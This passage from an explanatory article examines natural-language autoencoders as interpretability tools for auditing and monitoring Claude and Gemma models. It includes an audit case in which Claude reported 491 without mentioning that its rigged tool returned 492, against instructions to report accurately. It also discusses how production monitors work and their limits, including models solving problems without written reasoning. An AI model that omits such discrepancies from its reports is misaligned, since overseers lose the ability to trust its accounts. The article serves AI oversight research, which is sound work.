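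This example counts against the advice to trust repeated themes. Famous streamers were a repeated theme, and Gemma may have represented them, but they were not the reason for its choice. The description misled the reader even if it was true, much as accurate charts did on Correll's dashboard.

In other cases the descriptions helped. Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a way to prevent "compiler optimization", and the predictor at first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. The descriptions mentioned the optimization but not the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma had memorized a link between that piece of code and compiler optimization. The predictor raised its estimate that Gemma would make the same mistake with the code on its own from 25% to 72%, and Gemma did make it.

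Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether NLAs had been necessary for the discoveries in the original paper. They described four puzzling behaviors from that paper to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For every behavior and model, the cause that the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A tool could still be useful for choosing the right guess, but the NLA did not help in the prediction test, which measured something similar.

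The test is also limited because its readers were models rather than people, and because every behavior had a cause in the prompt that someone could find by changing the prompt. NLAs may be better suited to helping an auditor notice a hidden motive, which is not in the prompt.

### A fixed name or a fresh sentence

A case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows what a sentence can add to a label. Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer, despite instructions to report results accurately.

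The NLA's descriptions referred to deception at the token where Claude gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. They then used a separate method to trace which features had influenced the answer, and found that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A light labeled "deception" might have come on here just as it would for a planned lie, whereas the descriptions gave the researchers enough context to look for another explanation.

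An NLA also doesn't depend on a fixed dictionary, so it could in principle describe a lie for which an SAE has no feature. But a new sentence is harder to validate than a label. Someone can test a "deception" label on 1,000 conversations and estimate how often its flags will be right. A new sentence has no such record, and it usually makes several claims, each of which could be wrong. It may also sound more convincing. In the prediction test, Gemini's AUROC fell by 0.14 with the NLA's sentences and by 0.05 with the SAE's short labels, although the other two predictors showed almost no difference. These experiments didn't run the same comparison with human operators.

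In a large monitoring system, people can't read every description, so a second model has to read them and flag the worrying ones, as the grader did for test awareness. Its output is again a signal with a short label, which the company can validate like any other. The descriptions would be most useful after the second model flags something, when a reviewer needs to know where to look.

### From audits to live monitors

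The computation NLAs require limits how widely a company can use them. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

Seven months later, such tools were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Jack Lindsey, who works on the company's interpretability team, adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They are becoming more important because monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less effective. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

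The clearest examples of staff acting on NLA descriptions come from audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian. They suspected that its training data included prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language, and they found such data when they looked.

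If the descriptions had been wrong in this case, the researchers would have lost some time searching. But a reviewer of a live monitor may have to decide within minutes whether to stop a model, often without another way to check the description. Anthropic could test how much the descriptions help reviewers by planting known misbehavior among ordinary transcripts, then giving some reviewers the transcripts with descriptions and others only the transcripts. Including some descriptions known to be false would show how often reviewers reject them.
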